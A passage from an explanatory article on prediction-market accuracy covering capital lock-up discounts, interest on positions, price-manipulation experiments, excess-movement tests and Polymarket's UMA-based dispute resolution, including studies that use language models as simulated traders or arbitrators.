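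The average discount was 3.06, 4.36 or 6.89 percent a year, depending on how close the cutoff was to the top of the price range. These rates include more than lost interest, since traders may also want compensation for the risk that Polymarket fails or the resolver makes a mistake, and for the difficulty of selling quickly. The discount correlates only weakly with US Treasury yields, which it should follow if it reflected lost interest alone. Its correlation with rates on AAVE, a cryptocurrency lending service, is 0.365 over the whole period but weakened around the 2024 US election.

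The discount remains even after the outcome is known. Between the event and the official ruling, some holders of winning shares sell them for 99.9 cents instead of waiting. The buyers usually wait only hours, and the median trade by the 100 most active buyers earned the equivalent of 6.22 percent a year.

Gebele and Matthes next tested how much of the long-horizon error the discount explains. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the gap between the eventual payout and the price grew by about 1.7 cents for every additional 100 days. When they divided each price by the estimated discount, this growth fell by 48 percent with the smallest discount and 88 percent with the largest. When they estimated the discount on some events and applied it to others, the growth fell by 56 to 93 percent.

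The lower figures deserve more trust. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any real doubt left in the near-certain prices makes the estimated discount too large, and the 88 percent figure uses the prices with the most room for doubt. Their selection of markets may also exaggerate the pattern. They dropped markets that later reversed, which removes some cases in which a 95-cent favorite lost and makes the remaining favorites look underpriced. A longer wait leaves more time for a reversal, so this effect could grow with the horizon too.

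Gebele and Matthes also compared accuracy across horizons. In the following table, calibration error is the average squared gap between a price and how often events at that price happened. "Adjusted" means they divided the price by the estimated discount.

| Time to settlement | Brier score, raw | Brier score, adjusted | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, adjusted | Cut in calibration error |
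|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 days | 0.0323 | 0.0323 | 0.00310 | 0.00307 | 1% |
| 30–60 days | 0.0632 | 0.0630 | 0.00404 | 0.00383 | 5% |
| 60–120 days | 0.0849 | 0.0847 | 0.00326 | 0.00287 | 12% |
| 120–180 days | 0.0856 | 0.0849 | 0.00590 | 0.00518 | 12% |
| Over 180 days | 0.1070 | 0.1063 | 0.00492 | 0.00393 | 20% |

The Brier score is more than three times as high beyond 180 days as in the last month, and the adjustment improves it by less than 1 percent at every horizon. The discount therefore doesn't explain most of the deterioration, which presumably comes from the difficulty of predicting more distant events. The adjustment helps calibration more, but even in the longest group it removes only a fifth of the squared error, reducing the typical gap between price and frequency from about 7.0 to 6.3 percentage points.

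Thus the headline figure of 48 to 88 percent describes how underpricing grows with time among near-certain contracts, so it is little guide to a contract at 40 cents. Gebele and Matthes caution that the prices are midpoints between the best offers to buy and sell. These may be out of date when few people trade, which is most common on long questions. They also caution that they use the date on which a market actually settled, which traders had to guess.

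### Paying traders to wait

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on the locked-up money. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, began paying 4.05 percent a year on cash and open positions in October 2024. The rate varies with the Federal Reserve's and is now 3.50 percent for accounts with an average balance of at least $250.

Polymarket followed in September 2025, paying 4 percent a year from its own treasury on positions in selected markets. It said the aim was "to keep long-term pricing accurate". The markets named in blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* were political, such as those on the 2028 US presidential election and the leadership of Russia and China.

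If the position earns 4 percent interest, the certain No in the earlier example becomes attractive at 95 cents, because it earns about what the bank would pay, plus 5 cents at the end. Buyers should keep buying until No is close to a dollar and Yes is close to zero.

A less certain position is riskier than a savings account, even when it earns interest. Maresca points out that both exchanges pay interest on a position's current value. Someone who buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250, though she invested $500, and she loses the full $500 if the ruling goes against her. Traders who would otherwise own stocks also give up more than 4 percent. To address this, Antweiler proposes that the exchange invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk.

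Evidence from real markets is thin. Intrade paid interest on balances over $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found the bias. They suspect that the rate was too low or that too few traders qualified. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as one would expect if interest helps, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no Kalshi market lasting much longer than a year and a half had opened and resolved since the exchange introduced interest.

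### A simulated market

Maresca therefore used language models as traders. Each session had ten traders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each and instructions to maximize their final wealth. He told half that they had a high tolerance for risk and half that they had a medium one. The event's true probability was always either 5 or 95 percent. The traders weren't told this, but each received the results of 200 random draws made with the true probability. They traded Yes and No contracts for ten rounds and then divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one.

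The experiment had four versions, with 100 sessions each. The event resolved in either four days or two years, and positions earned either no interest or the safe rate. Over two years the safe investment returned 8 percent, and the risky one returned 20 percent on average. Over four days both returned almost nothing.

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
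|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between best offers to buy and sell, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 percentage points. With interest, the increase was only 0.12 points. The traders reported their own probability estimates, and final prices were further from those estimates when the wait was long. This suggests they knew about some of the errors but didn't think it worthwhile to correct them.

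Maresca had extended Antweiler's model to this setting, and it predicted a bias of about 6 points, which would put the price at about 11 cents when the true probability is 5 percent. That is near the top of the range implied by the reasoning behind the earlier table, since traders who could earn a safe 8 percent elsewhere would have no reason to buy No while Yes cost 12 cents or less. The simulated prices stayed much closer to the true probability. One plausible reason is that a price of 11 cents also requires buyers, and few traders who had seen about ten successes in 200 draws would want to pay that much for Yes.

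The evidence is much stronger for an effect on participation than for one on accuracy. The long wait cut the share of wealth in contracts by more than three quarters, and interest restored most of it. Maresca argues that this may matter more than the small gain in accuracy, since thin markets are easier to manipulate. The 83 percent figure is a ratio of two small numbers and depends on how the price is measured. Maresca used the last trade. The final-round effect of the longer wait drops to 0.40 points if the price is instead the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, and neither that effect nor the benefit of interest is then statistically significant.

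Maresca's simulation separates the effect of locking up money from the difficulty of predicting distant events, because he knew the true probability and gave traders equally good information at both horizons. On Intrade, distant events may have been harder to predict, which he thinks could explain why Page and Clemen found a larger bias. But a language model told to tolerate risk may not behave like a person who does. Maresca cites earlier work in which markets of language models produced much weaker bubbles than markets of people. He considers this difference a minor problem because opportunity cost affects rational traders too.

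For questions about AI, a more serious limit of the design is that all the trading took place before the two years began, so nobody could buy in the hope of selling after later news. The experiment measured how waiting affected prices when everyone had to wait, and it can't show what happens when people who plan to resell replace patient traders.

### When interest on some markets hurts others

Paying interest only on selected markets could make prices worse in others. Gebele and Matthes describe how this might happen on Polymarket. A trader buys both Yes and No in a market that earns the 4 percent reward. The pair costs a dollar and will pay a dollar however the market resolves, so she earns the reward without betting on the outcome. She then has little reason to buy a near-certain contract in an unrewarded market unless it returns more than 4 percent a year.

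Suppose traders used to accept a return of 3 percent a year on a No share that was certain to pay $1 in five years, and so paid 86 cents for it. If they now want 4 percent, they will pay only 82. The highest price at which Yes can trade rises from 14 to 18 cents, although nothing about the event has changed. The price of an AI question outside the rewarded list would be distorted in this way. Gebele and Matthes had not clearly seen the effect in recent data, and it would disappear if the exchange paid the same rate on every market.

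### Giving the money back early

An exchange can also tie up traders' money for less time. A play-money site could lend traders part of their stake and collect the loan when the question resolves. A trader still loses if she is wrong, but she can use the loan to bet on other questions in the meantime. This is much easier for a site that issues its own currency than for an exchange that would have to lend real dollars to people who may not repay them.

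On some questions with several possible answers, Polymarket can release real money without lending any. Suppose a question asks which of three companies will be first to do X, and exactly one must win. A trader holds No on company A and No on company B. Each share pays a dollar if its company doesn't win, so she is certain to get one dollar and gets a second only if C wins. Polymarket lets her exchange the two shares for a dollar in cash now and a Yes share on C.

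In general, a trader with No shares on *m* different answers can convert them into *m* − 1 dollars and one Yes share on each of the remaining answers. Only the money in the Yes shares stays locked up until the question resolves, so when all *m* answers are very unlikely, the discount on a single No share shrinks to roughly 1/*m* of what it was. With eight companies, seven of them hopeless, and five years to go, No on a hopeless company should trade at about 97.5 cents instead of 82, so its Yes share can cost at most about 2.5 cents.

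Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in Polymarket's convertible markets trade closer to a dollar than those in its other markets at most horizons. Such contracts also trade closer to a dollar on questions with six to eight answers than on those with three to five. Gebele and Matthes consider this cleaner evidence than the comparison with Kalshi, because the discount has to shrink if traders can convert cheaply. Fees weaken the effect, since traders convert only when the gain exceeds the cost.

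Conversion works only if exactly one answer can be correct. A deadline ladder, a set of contracts on the same question with different deadlines, usually fails this test because "by 2030" and "by 2035" can both come true. A single yes-or-no contract on 2035 has no other answers to convert into. Gebele and Matthes argue that exchanges should direct interest to contracts like these, where all the money stays locked, rather than to convertible markets whose discount is already small.

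## Do traders in real markets bet on later prices instead of the event?

In spring 2025 Polymarket listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. The price of a Yes share reached 5 cents within days and then settled at about 3. Hardly anyone trading the contract can have believed in a 3 percent chance, so motives other than disagreement about the event must explain most of the price.

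The No side is easy to understand, since buyers were earning a return for locking up their money until December. Bettors put about $3.3 million on the question over the year, most of it on No, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). The contract resolved No, and people who had bought No in April earned the equivalent of 5.5 percent a year, more than a Treasury bill paid.

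It is less obvious why anyone bought Yes. Parry (2026), in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, relays the theory that the buyers were betting on other traders' need for cash. Suppose a trader holds No, which she could sell for 94 cents, and sees an election contract that costs 70 cents and that she thinks is worth 85. Keeping No would earn her a safe 6 cents by December, but moving the 94 cents into the election contract would earn about 20 cents on average. If enough No holders sell at once for this reason, No falls to 94 cents and Yes rises to 6. Someone who bought Yes at 3 cents has then doubled her money, whether or not she expects Jesus to return.

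A trader who buys Yes loses money while she waits for the rush for cash. If No buyers want a return of 4 percent a year, the price of Yes can fall from about 3 cents with nine months left to about 0.3 cents with one month left, or roughly a third of a cent a month. She profits only if the rush is larger or earlier than the price already reflects.

Something like this happened in 2024. In late October, contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky and Donald Trump winning Massachusetts traded at around 0.3 cents. On election day they reached about 1.5 cents, apparently because No holders wanted money for other election bets. Nervousness about the result could have caused a similar jump, but a fivefold rise seems too large to explain that way.

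People who bought Yes in 2025 may have had other motives. Some may have sincerely believed, though the Gospel of Matthew says that nobody knows the day. Others may have bought as a joke, or because they feared a wrong ruling, which Polymarket would have had strong reasons to overturn. Polymarket also pays traders for keeping offers open, and when a price is below 10 cents, they must offer both to buy and to sell. A trader who wants the reward then has to offer to buy Yes even if she thinks it is worthless. We can't tell from prices alone how much each motive contributed. But a trader acting on the cash theory or collecting the reward doesn't need any view about the event.

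### A contract on the price of another contract

Polymarket listed the question again for 2026, and in early February it added a second contract on the price of the first. According to the rules Struct reproduces, the second contract would pay if "Christ returns before 2027" traded above 5 percent for most of the minutes between midnight and 1 a.m. on February 17.

Holders of the new contract therefore had a reason to buy Yes in the original market. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) put the new contract at about 25 cents. Someone who bought 10,000 shares at that price would gain $7,500 if the original price stayed above 5 cents for half an hour, so they could lose a few thousand dollars pushing it there and still profit. Gizmodo reported that traders pushed the original price from around 3 cents to 4.7. One user commented that the new market was "100% manipulation".

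They seem to have failed. Orrery's *The market moved* recorded the new contract falling 15.4 cents to zero in a day. But on February 19, two days after the deadline, Edelstein (2026) found the original contract still at 4 cents, with about $22 million traded.

If the new contract had been the only reason for the rise, the price should have started falling once that contract closed. People had at least one other reason to trade. Capozzalo and Squiffs (2026) reported in *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* that a user had accidentally put $70,000 of trading rewards on the Christ market, and that volume was surging. Traders clearly had an incentive to move the price, but it is less clear how much of the rise came from that incentive.

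The same temptation exists wherever a contract pays on a price that traders can move. Polymarket runs contracts that settle on bitcoin's price every five minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that moving bitcoin's price by a few hundredths of a percent near the end of a close contract can change which side wins.

### Pushing 817 prices at random

Anecdotes about odd contracts don't show how long a price change caused by an uninformed trade lasts in an ordinary market. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, where users trade a play currency called mana. During most of the experiment, users could convert mana into charity donations at 100 mana to the dollar.

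Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to one of three treatments: buying Yes until the price rose 5 percentage points, buying No until it fell 5 points, or doing nothing. They left out markets that would cost more than 200 mana (about $2) to move. Because the direction was random, their trades contained no information about the event, and traders who cared only about the event had no reason to leave the price at its new level.

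Immediately afterwards the average prices in the two pushed groups were 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. The gap closed slowly:

| Time after the push | Gap remaining, in percentage points | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Some markets had resolved by day 60, which wipes out any push. Among the 771 still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

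Recovery depended on the market. After a week, the remaining gaps were:

| Type of market | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Metaculus had the same question | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| At least the median number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| At least the median number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| At least the median total volume | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the difference for total volume is far from significant. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, other people undid 37 percent of the push within a week.

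Much of the push may have lasted partly because traders learn from the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, each trader's belief is a mixture of her own estimate and the current price. If traders ignore the price, simulated markets of 11 traders undo about 40 percent of a push and then stop, because cautious traders with limited money will only bet so much against it. If traders simply adopt the price as their belief, they undo none of it. Prices recovered faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, which fits this explanation, since traders on those questions had another number to consult. But neglect probably also explains a good deal, since a forgotten market would keep a wrong price too, and the average market had only 27 traders when the push came.

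The effect persisted when Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with real money, on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Each push moved the price by 4 points and cost $15.72 on average. The gap shrank over the following six days but was still visible each day. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were busier. Among markets with trading in the previous day, traders undid 43 percent of the push in the dollar version and 51 percent in the mana version.

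Many of the 817 questions concerned AI and the speed of its development, but none had a distant resolution date, because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025. They did this partly because very long markets would be less representative of other exchanges, and partly because they suspected such markets would be easier to manipulate.

When prices recover slowly from uninformed trades, a trader who must sell before resolution can gain more from predicting those trades than from knowing the fair price. Suppose a random seller pushes a contract from 50 cents to 45, and a trader correctly believes that 50 was fair. If she buys at 45 and holds to the end, she expects to gain 5 cents. If she must sell after 30 days, the experiment's averages give her about 1.6 cents, which a two-cent gap between the best offers to buy and sell would cancel. A trader who foresees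 a wave of uninformed buying does better, because she can buy before it and sell a month later with more than two thirds of the rise still in place.

The trader pushing the price is in a worse position than either of them. Her purchases raise the price and her sales lower it again, so she gains only if others have followed her or if she earns money from the higher price in some other way, as she could through the February contract.

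### Telling a price that follows the world from one that follows the crowd

A price that rose because of real news has no tendency to fall back, but one that rose because traders were copying each other should fall on average as the outcome becomes clear. The Manifold experiment tests for this reversal cleanly because Rasooly and Rozzi knew which price moves reflected no news, whereas an observer of ordinary market data has to guess.

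Traders' comments might help identify crowd-driven price moves. Sultan (2026), in *The Conversation Turns First*, studied the comment threads of 79 non-political Polymarket markets. In active markets, the amount of discussion predicted a burst of trading within 18 hours almost as well as the trading record did, but it was much less useful for predicting which outcome would be ahead. In 23 of 27 markets, opinion in the comments turned against the leading outcome before it lost the lead, but adding this to the price data did not clearly improve forecasts of when the lead would change. Sultan did not test whether price rises that followed heavy discussion later faded, and news could have caused both the discussion and the trading.

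*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test that doesn't require anyone to classify the news. It rests on the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. For a probability *p*, the test measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at certainty, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*.

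The chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to zero or 100 percent, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

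This holds for any sensible sequence of beliefs. If the probability moves from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

A rational forecaster's next probability equals her current one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. If movement consistently exceeds the fall in uncertainty, the forecaster or market is reacting to something other than information about the outcome.

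The 2035 contract at 40 cents starts with uncertainty of 0.24, so its expected movement under rational updating is also 0.24 over the whole nine years, including the final jump to zero or a dollar. If enthusiasm and disappointment moved the price back and forth between 40 and 50 cents every month, 108 moves of 0.01 each would add up to 1.08, four and a half times the expected total. Even that would not be enough to reject rational updating for a single contract, because one eventful history can be bad luck. The simplest bound in the paper requires total movement above 4.8 to reject it with 95 percent confidence. The test works much better on many contracts at once.

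Augenblick and Rabin ran this test on trades made during play in 286,257 sporting events at Betfair, a British betting exchange. Movement was 1.046 times the fall in uncertainty, or 1.012 times after they dropped very small trades. Individual people did worse, with a ratio of 1.20 among 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Volunteers who moved their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. They weren't paid for accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a market, but it gives little support to the idea that trading always amplifies swings in people's forecasts.

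A sports match is over in hours, however, and the timing of excess movement matters. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses betting and stock options data to compare movement and uncertainty at different distances from resolution. Prices moved too much early on and too little near the end. In the options data, uncertainty hardly fell until a few weeks before expiry, yet the beliefs implied by prices kept going back and forth. This could happen if people traded on each other's reactions when the payout was far away, or if they read too much into weak evidence, which is the paper's explanation.

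The test is harder to apply to long-dated contracts because small price bounces add up. If trades switch randomly between buyers' and sellers' offers two cents apart, and an analyst records one price a day, the switching alone adds about 0.66 of movement over nine years, almost three times the 2035 contract's allowance. Recording one price a month cuts this to about 0.02. The test also does not detect a price that is wrong but steady.

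*Volatility in Prediction Markets*, by Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026), offers a benchmark for how much a contract's price should move over a shorter part of its life. One part of their model spreads the remaining uncertainty over the time left, so the expected squared move over a short period is *p*(1 − *p*) times that period's share of the remaining time. At 40 cents with nine years to go, the typical move would be just under one cent in a day and about 8 cents in three months. Xi and colleagues found that the formula forecast hourly volatility on Kalshi better than standard financial models did. They did not use it to look for excess movement, and bursts of AI news would violate its assumption that traders learn at a steady rate.

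### How many traders leave early

A third kind of evidence is whether people sell before resolution. The best figures come from *Prediction Arena* (2026), which let AI models trade on prediction markets and found that they closed 51 to 83 percent of their positions early, depending on the model. Most models lost money on average on these exits and did better on positions they held to settlement. But the large majority of the settled positions on Kalshi were in weather markets, so the result is weak evidence of how people trade contracts that have years to run.

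There is less evidence about human traders than one would expect, given that Polymarket's trades are public. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) followed 985 apparently skilled Polymarket accounts for a week in October 2026. Additions to existing positions made up 55.3 percent of the recorded observations, partial reductions 3.9 percent, and complete exits 0.4 percent. These traders seem patient, but the paper warns that a week is too short to tell whether they would hold until resolution.

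The time left until resolution when they bought also matters. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a median of 110 days between purchase and resolution for accounts with a strong preference for long shots, and 19 days for the rest. Most Polymarket accounts are therefore trading on questions that will resolve soon, so holding to the end takes little patience.

Even a complete count of exits would not reliably show which traders were betting on later prices. A trader who bought at 40 cents because she thought the contract was worth 60 may sell when the price reaches 60, even though she was betting on the event. A trader who meant to resell may fail to find a buyer and hold to resolution. On Polymarket, a trader can also exit a Yes position by buying No and redeeming the pair, which a count of sales would miss.

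No published study appears to have applied the reversal test, the excess-movement test or a count of early exits to long-dated AI contracts. It is therefore unclear whether their prices reflect expectations about AI or about other traders, but Polymarket's public trading record should make it possible to find out.

### Traders who push prices back

There is good evidence that some people make money by correcting prices. Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues studied $13.76 billion of Polymarket trading by 1.72 million accounts between 2023 and 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, they found that about 3 percent of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the eventual outcome, and that these traders tended to react first to new information. If so, prices can still be accurate when thousands of people trade on jokes or hunches.

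*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* supports this with trades from Kalshi's 2024 election markets. Where occasional traders lived helped predict which side they bet on, but this was not true of those who made more than 100 trades, who accounted for most of the volume. Skilled traders can correct a price only if they can bet enough. The paper reports that positions followed party registration more closely on PredictIt in 2016, where nobody could put more than $850 into a contract.

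Some of the money in prediction markets goes to people who are good at trading, whatever they think of the event, so concentrated profits are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5 percent of the profits, but that the winners tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them. Joshua Della Vedova, whose work is summarized in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found almost no relation between forecasting accuracy and profit. The more accurate traders usually bought after the price already reflected the information.

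The strongest results for accuracy also come from short horizons. *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a City AM article by one of Gómez-Cram's team, reports that prediction markets correctly predicted 78 percent of company earnings announcements a day ahead, against 62 percent for analysts. A trader who corrects such a price is paid the next day. The right answer to the Christ contract was never in doubt, and traders had exchanged more than $70 million on it by December 2026, yet Yes traded between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year. Skilled traders could see the error, but correcting it further paid too little to justify the wait.

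## What happens to a price when people disagree about how the question will be judged?

Everyone could see the right answer to the Christ contract, but on other questions traders can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether it will satisfy the contract. A contract on "AI does X" may not specify whether an AI system must do X reliably and unaided or whether one supervised success is enough. A trader then has to estimate both what AI will do and how the resolver will interpret the rules.

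### Adding up the readings

If traders pay what they expect the contract to return, its price is a sum over the possible readings:

price = sum of (chance that the resolver applies a reading × chance of a Yes under that reading).

Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of doing X by 2035 under a strict reading and a 90 percent chance under a loose one, and traders think the resolver is equally likely to apply either. The price is

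0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55.

Now the resolver rules leniently on a similar question, and traders come to think the loose reading is 70 percent likely. The price becomes

0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.69.

The price has risen by 14 cents without any news about AI. If the two readings had stayed equally likely, the same rise would have required the chance under the strict reading to go from 20 to 48 percent.

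A vague question also changes what a forecaster should study. Anything that satisfies the strict reading satisfies the loose one too, so in 20 percent of possible futures the answer is Yes either way, and in 10 percent it is No either way. In the remaining 70 percent, it depends on the resolver. If the resolver's choice of reading has nothing to do with how AI develops, three forecasters can expect these Brier scores:

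| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the probabilities above | 0.55 | 0.248 |
| Exactly what AI will do by 2035 | 0, 0.50 or 1 | 0.175 |
| Which reading the resolver will apply | 0.20 or 0.90 | 0.125 |

In this example, knowing which reading the resolver will use helps more than perfect foresight about AI, but only because the readings are far apart. If they gave 50 and 60 percent, the price would still be 0.55, but perfect foresight about AI would cut the expected score to 0.025, while knowing the reading would cut it only to 0.245. The price alone therefore doesn't show which kind of knowledge would help more.

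*Evidence Markets* proposes markets that traders settle by submitting evidence, and it mathematically models the gap between an event and the ruling on it. Its running example is a market on which of two language models is better at some task, a question with no official answer. Traders submit test questions, and each model's score is the share it answers correctly. Once enough questions have arrived, the market picks the winner at random, with the higher-scoring model more likely to win.

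Suppose a trader knows that model A will score 60 percent and model B 50 percent. With one plausible setting for the draw, A wins 73 percent of the time, so she should pay no more than 73 cents for a contract on A, even though she is certain A is better. She can also change those odds through the evidence she submits or withholds. If one test question in a market of 100 questions widened the gap between the models by a point, A's chance would rise to 75 percent. In a market of 1,000, one question would have about a tenth of that effect. *Evidence Markets* proves a limit on this influence, so a trader can gain very little by hiding evidence.

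### Who makes the ruling

In ordinary markets, somebody rules on the outcome, and a trader who wants to predict the ruling has to know who makes it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how Kalshi's staff check the outcome against sources named in advance, such as government statistics or league results. An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. On Manifold, the person who wrote a question normally resolves it, so traders are betting partly on that person's judgment, though they can ask the person what the wording means.

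Polymarket leaves contested rulings to holders of the UMA token. It adopted this system in 2022. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, outsourcing the rulings strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was outside the jurisdiction of the US derivatives regulator.

The first dispute resets the question for a new proposal, and the token holders vote only after a second dispute. A proposed answer can be Yes, No or an even split. Originally anyone could propose an answer, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports a change that restricts proposing to an approved list. Both proposers and challengers have to post a bond.

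Voters can also choose "too early", which sends the question back to wait for an answer. Votes count in proportion to the tokens each voter has locked up, and they stay secret until voting closes. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. When a challenge succeeds, the challenger recovers the bond and receives half of the proposer's, as Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* explains. Kota says the process usually takes two to four days.

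### A vote that rewards agreement

A system that penalizes wrong votes has to define the right one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that where a vote is final, the winning side defines the correct answer. A UMA voter therefore loses tokens for being outvoted, whether or not she was mistaken.

Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2026) observe in *SoK*, their survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, that rewarding voters for siding with the majority puts them in a beauty contest of their own. A voter might be 80 percent sure that the answer is Yes but see a 90 percent chance that the majority will vote No. If siding with the majority earns one token and opposing it loses one, a Yes vote loses her 0.8 tokens on average and a No vote gains her 0.8, whatever she believes the answer to be. A trader who wants to predict the ruling therefore has to predict how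 the voters will expect one another to vote.

The standard defence is that the truth is the natural point of agreement. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, the option people choose when they have to coordinate without talking, because it stands out to all of them. If a team won 5–3, each voter expects the others to report that it won, and nobody gains by reporting anything else. The secret ballot helps because voters can't copy the largest holders. Voters also own the token, whose value depends on people trusting the rulings. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, told Tim Craig of DL News that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules for the system's long-run health.

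Some evidence supports this defence. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave language models 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA had settled, and told them to search only for information published before each vote. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the voters in 90 percent of cases. The models had no tokens to lose and no bets on the outcomes, so it seems that an outsider could reach most of the rulings from the rules and the news. But the agreement may overstate the voters' independence, because the models could have read commentary predicting the vote, and many disputes are easy.

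Votes can also go against plain facts. In March 2025, about $7 million had traded on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed Yes although the two countries had made no qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but voters upheld it. Rahman and colleagues warn that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly committed to something else. By their count, five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA votes and thirteen controlled more than 65 percent, enough to pass a ruling.

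Some voters also have money on the answer. A Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026, reported by Finance Magnates, linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct stake in the contract. This doesn't show that those voters changed any outcomes. The main deterrent to a corrupt ruling is that it would lower the price of UMA's token, but Liu and colleagues note that this loss is unrelated to what a voter might win on a particular market.

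The Schelling defence is weakest on vague questions, where no answer stands out as true and voters need something else to agree on. According to Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy*, UMA relied heavily on precedent and on the spirit of the question, and it treated the market price as a sign of how people expected the question to resolve. That makes the process circular. Traders sell Yes down to 5 cents because they expect the voters to say No, and the voters can then take that price as a reason to say No.

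### How often people challenge a ruling

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs Polymarket's rulings through November 2025 from blockchain records. The data contain 159,447 proposed answers and 1,604 disputes, about one dispute per hundred proposals.

Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer before the specified resolution time, so many of these disputes had little to do with what the rules meant. But whether a proposal is early can also depend on interpretation, because a Yes proposed before the deadline looks premature to anyone who thinks nothing has met the criteria yet.

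Nechepurenko also found 1,549 clarifications by the questions' creators, nearly as many as there were disputes. In 1,426 of the 1,711 links between a clarification and a request for a ruling, the clarification came before anyone had proposed an answer. Polymarket normally files the request when it opens a market, so most clarifications arrived while people were still trading. A clarification can instantly change the odds between two readings of a question, and Rahman and colleagues point out that traders who miss it are at a disadvantage.

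A Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. Strategy later disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31, but the contract resolved No after a UMA vote. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* covers a lawsuit by two holders of Yes shares, who allege that Polymarket added language that in effect required public confirmation of a sale by the deadline. They say they were right about the event and lost because the criteria changed.

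The dispute rate looks even lower in more recent data. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, collected 802,863 resolved Polymarket contracts listed between January 2023 and May 2026. Among the 529,408 with a record of the resolution process, only 0.31 percent were disputed. But 74 percent of the full sample dated from 2026, when Polymarket began listing large numbers of short, repetitive contracts, such as those on 15-minute cryptocurrency price moves. A price feed can settle these with almost no room for argument, so they lower the overall dispute rate.

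We can infer very little from this average about a vague question due in 2035. Both datasets can count disputes only on questions that have reached the point of a ruling, which excludes contracts with years to run. In Nechepurenko's data, 29,430 of 185,550 questions were still open at the cutoff. Disputes are also concentrated in heavily traded contracts. Among the contracts whose dispute record Mahrous could see, the disputed 0.31 percent accounted for 8.6 percent of trading volume.

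### The Zelenskyy suit market

One of the largest disputes was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. Zelenskyy usually wore military-style clothes. On June 24 he attended a NATO summit in trousers, a shirt without a tie, and a dark jacket with patch pockets on the chest. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit.

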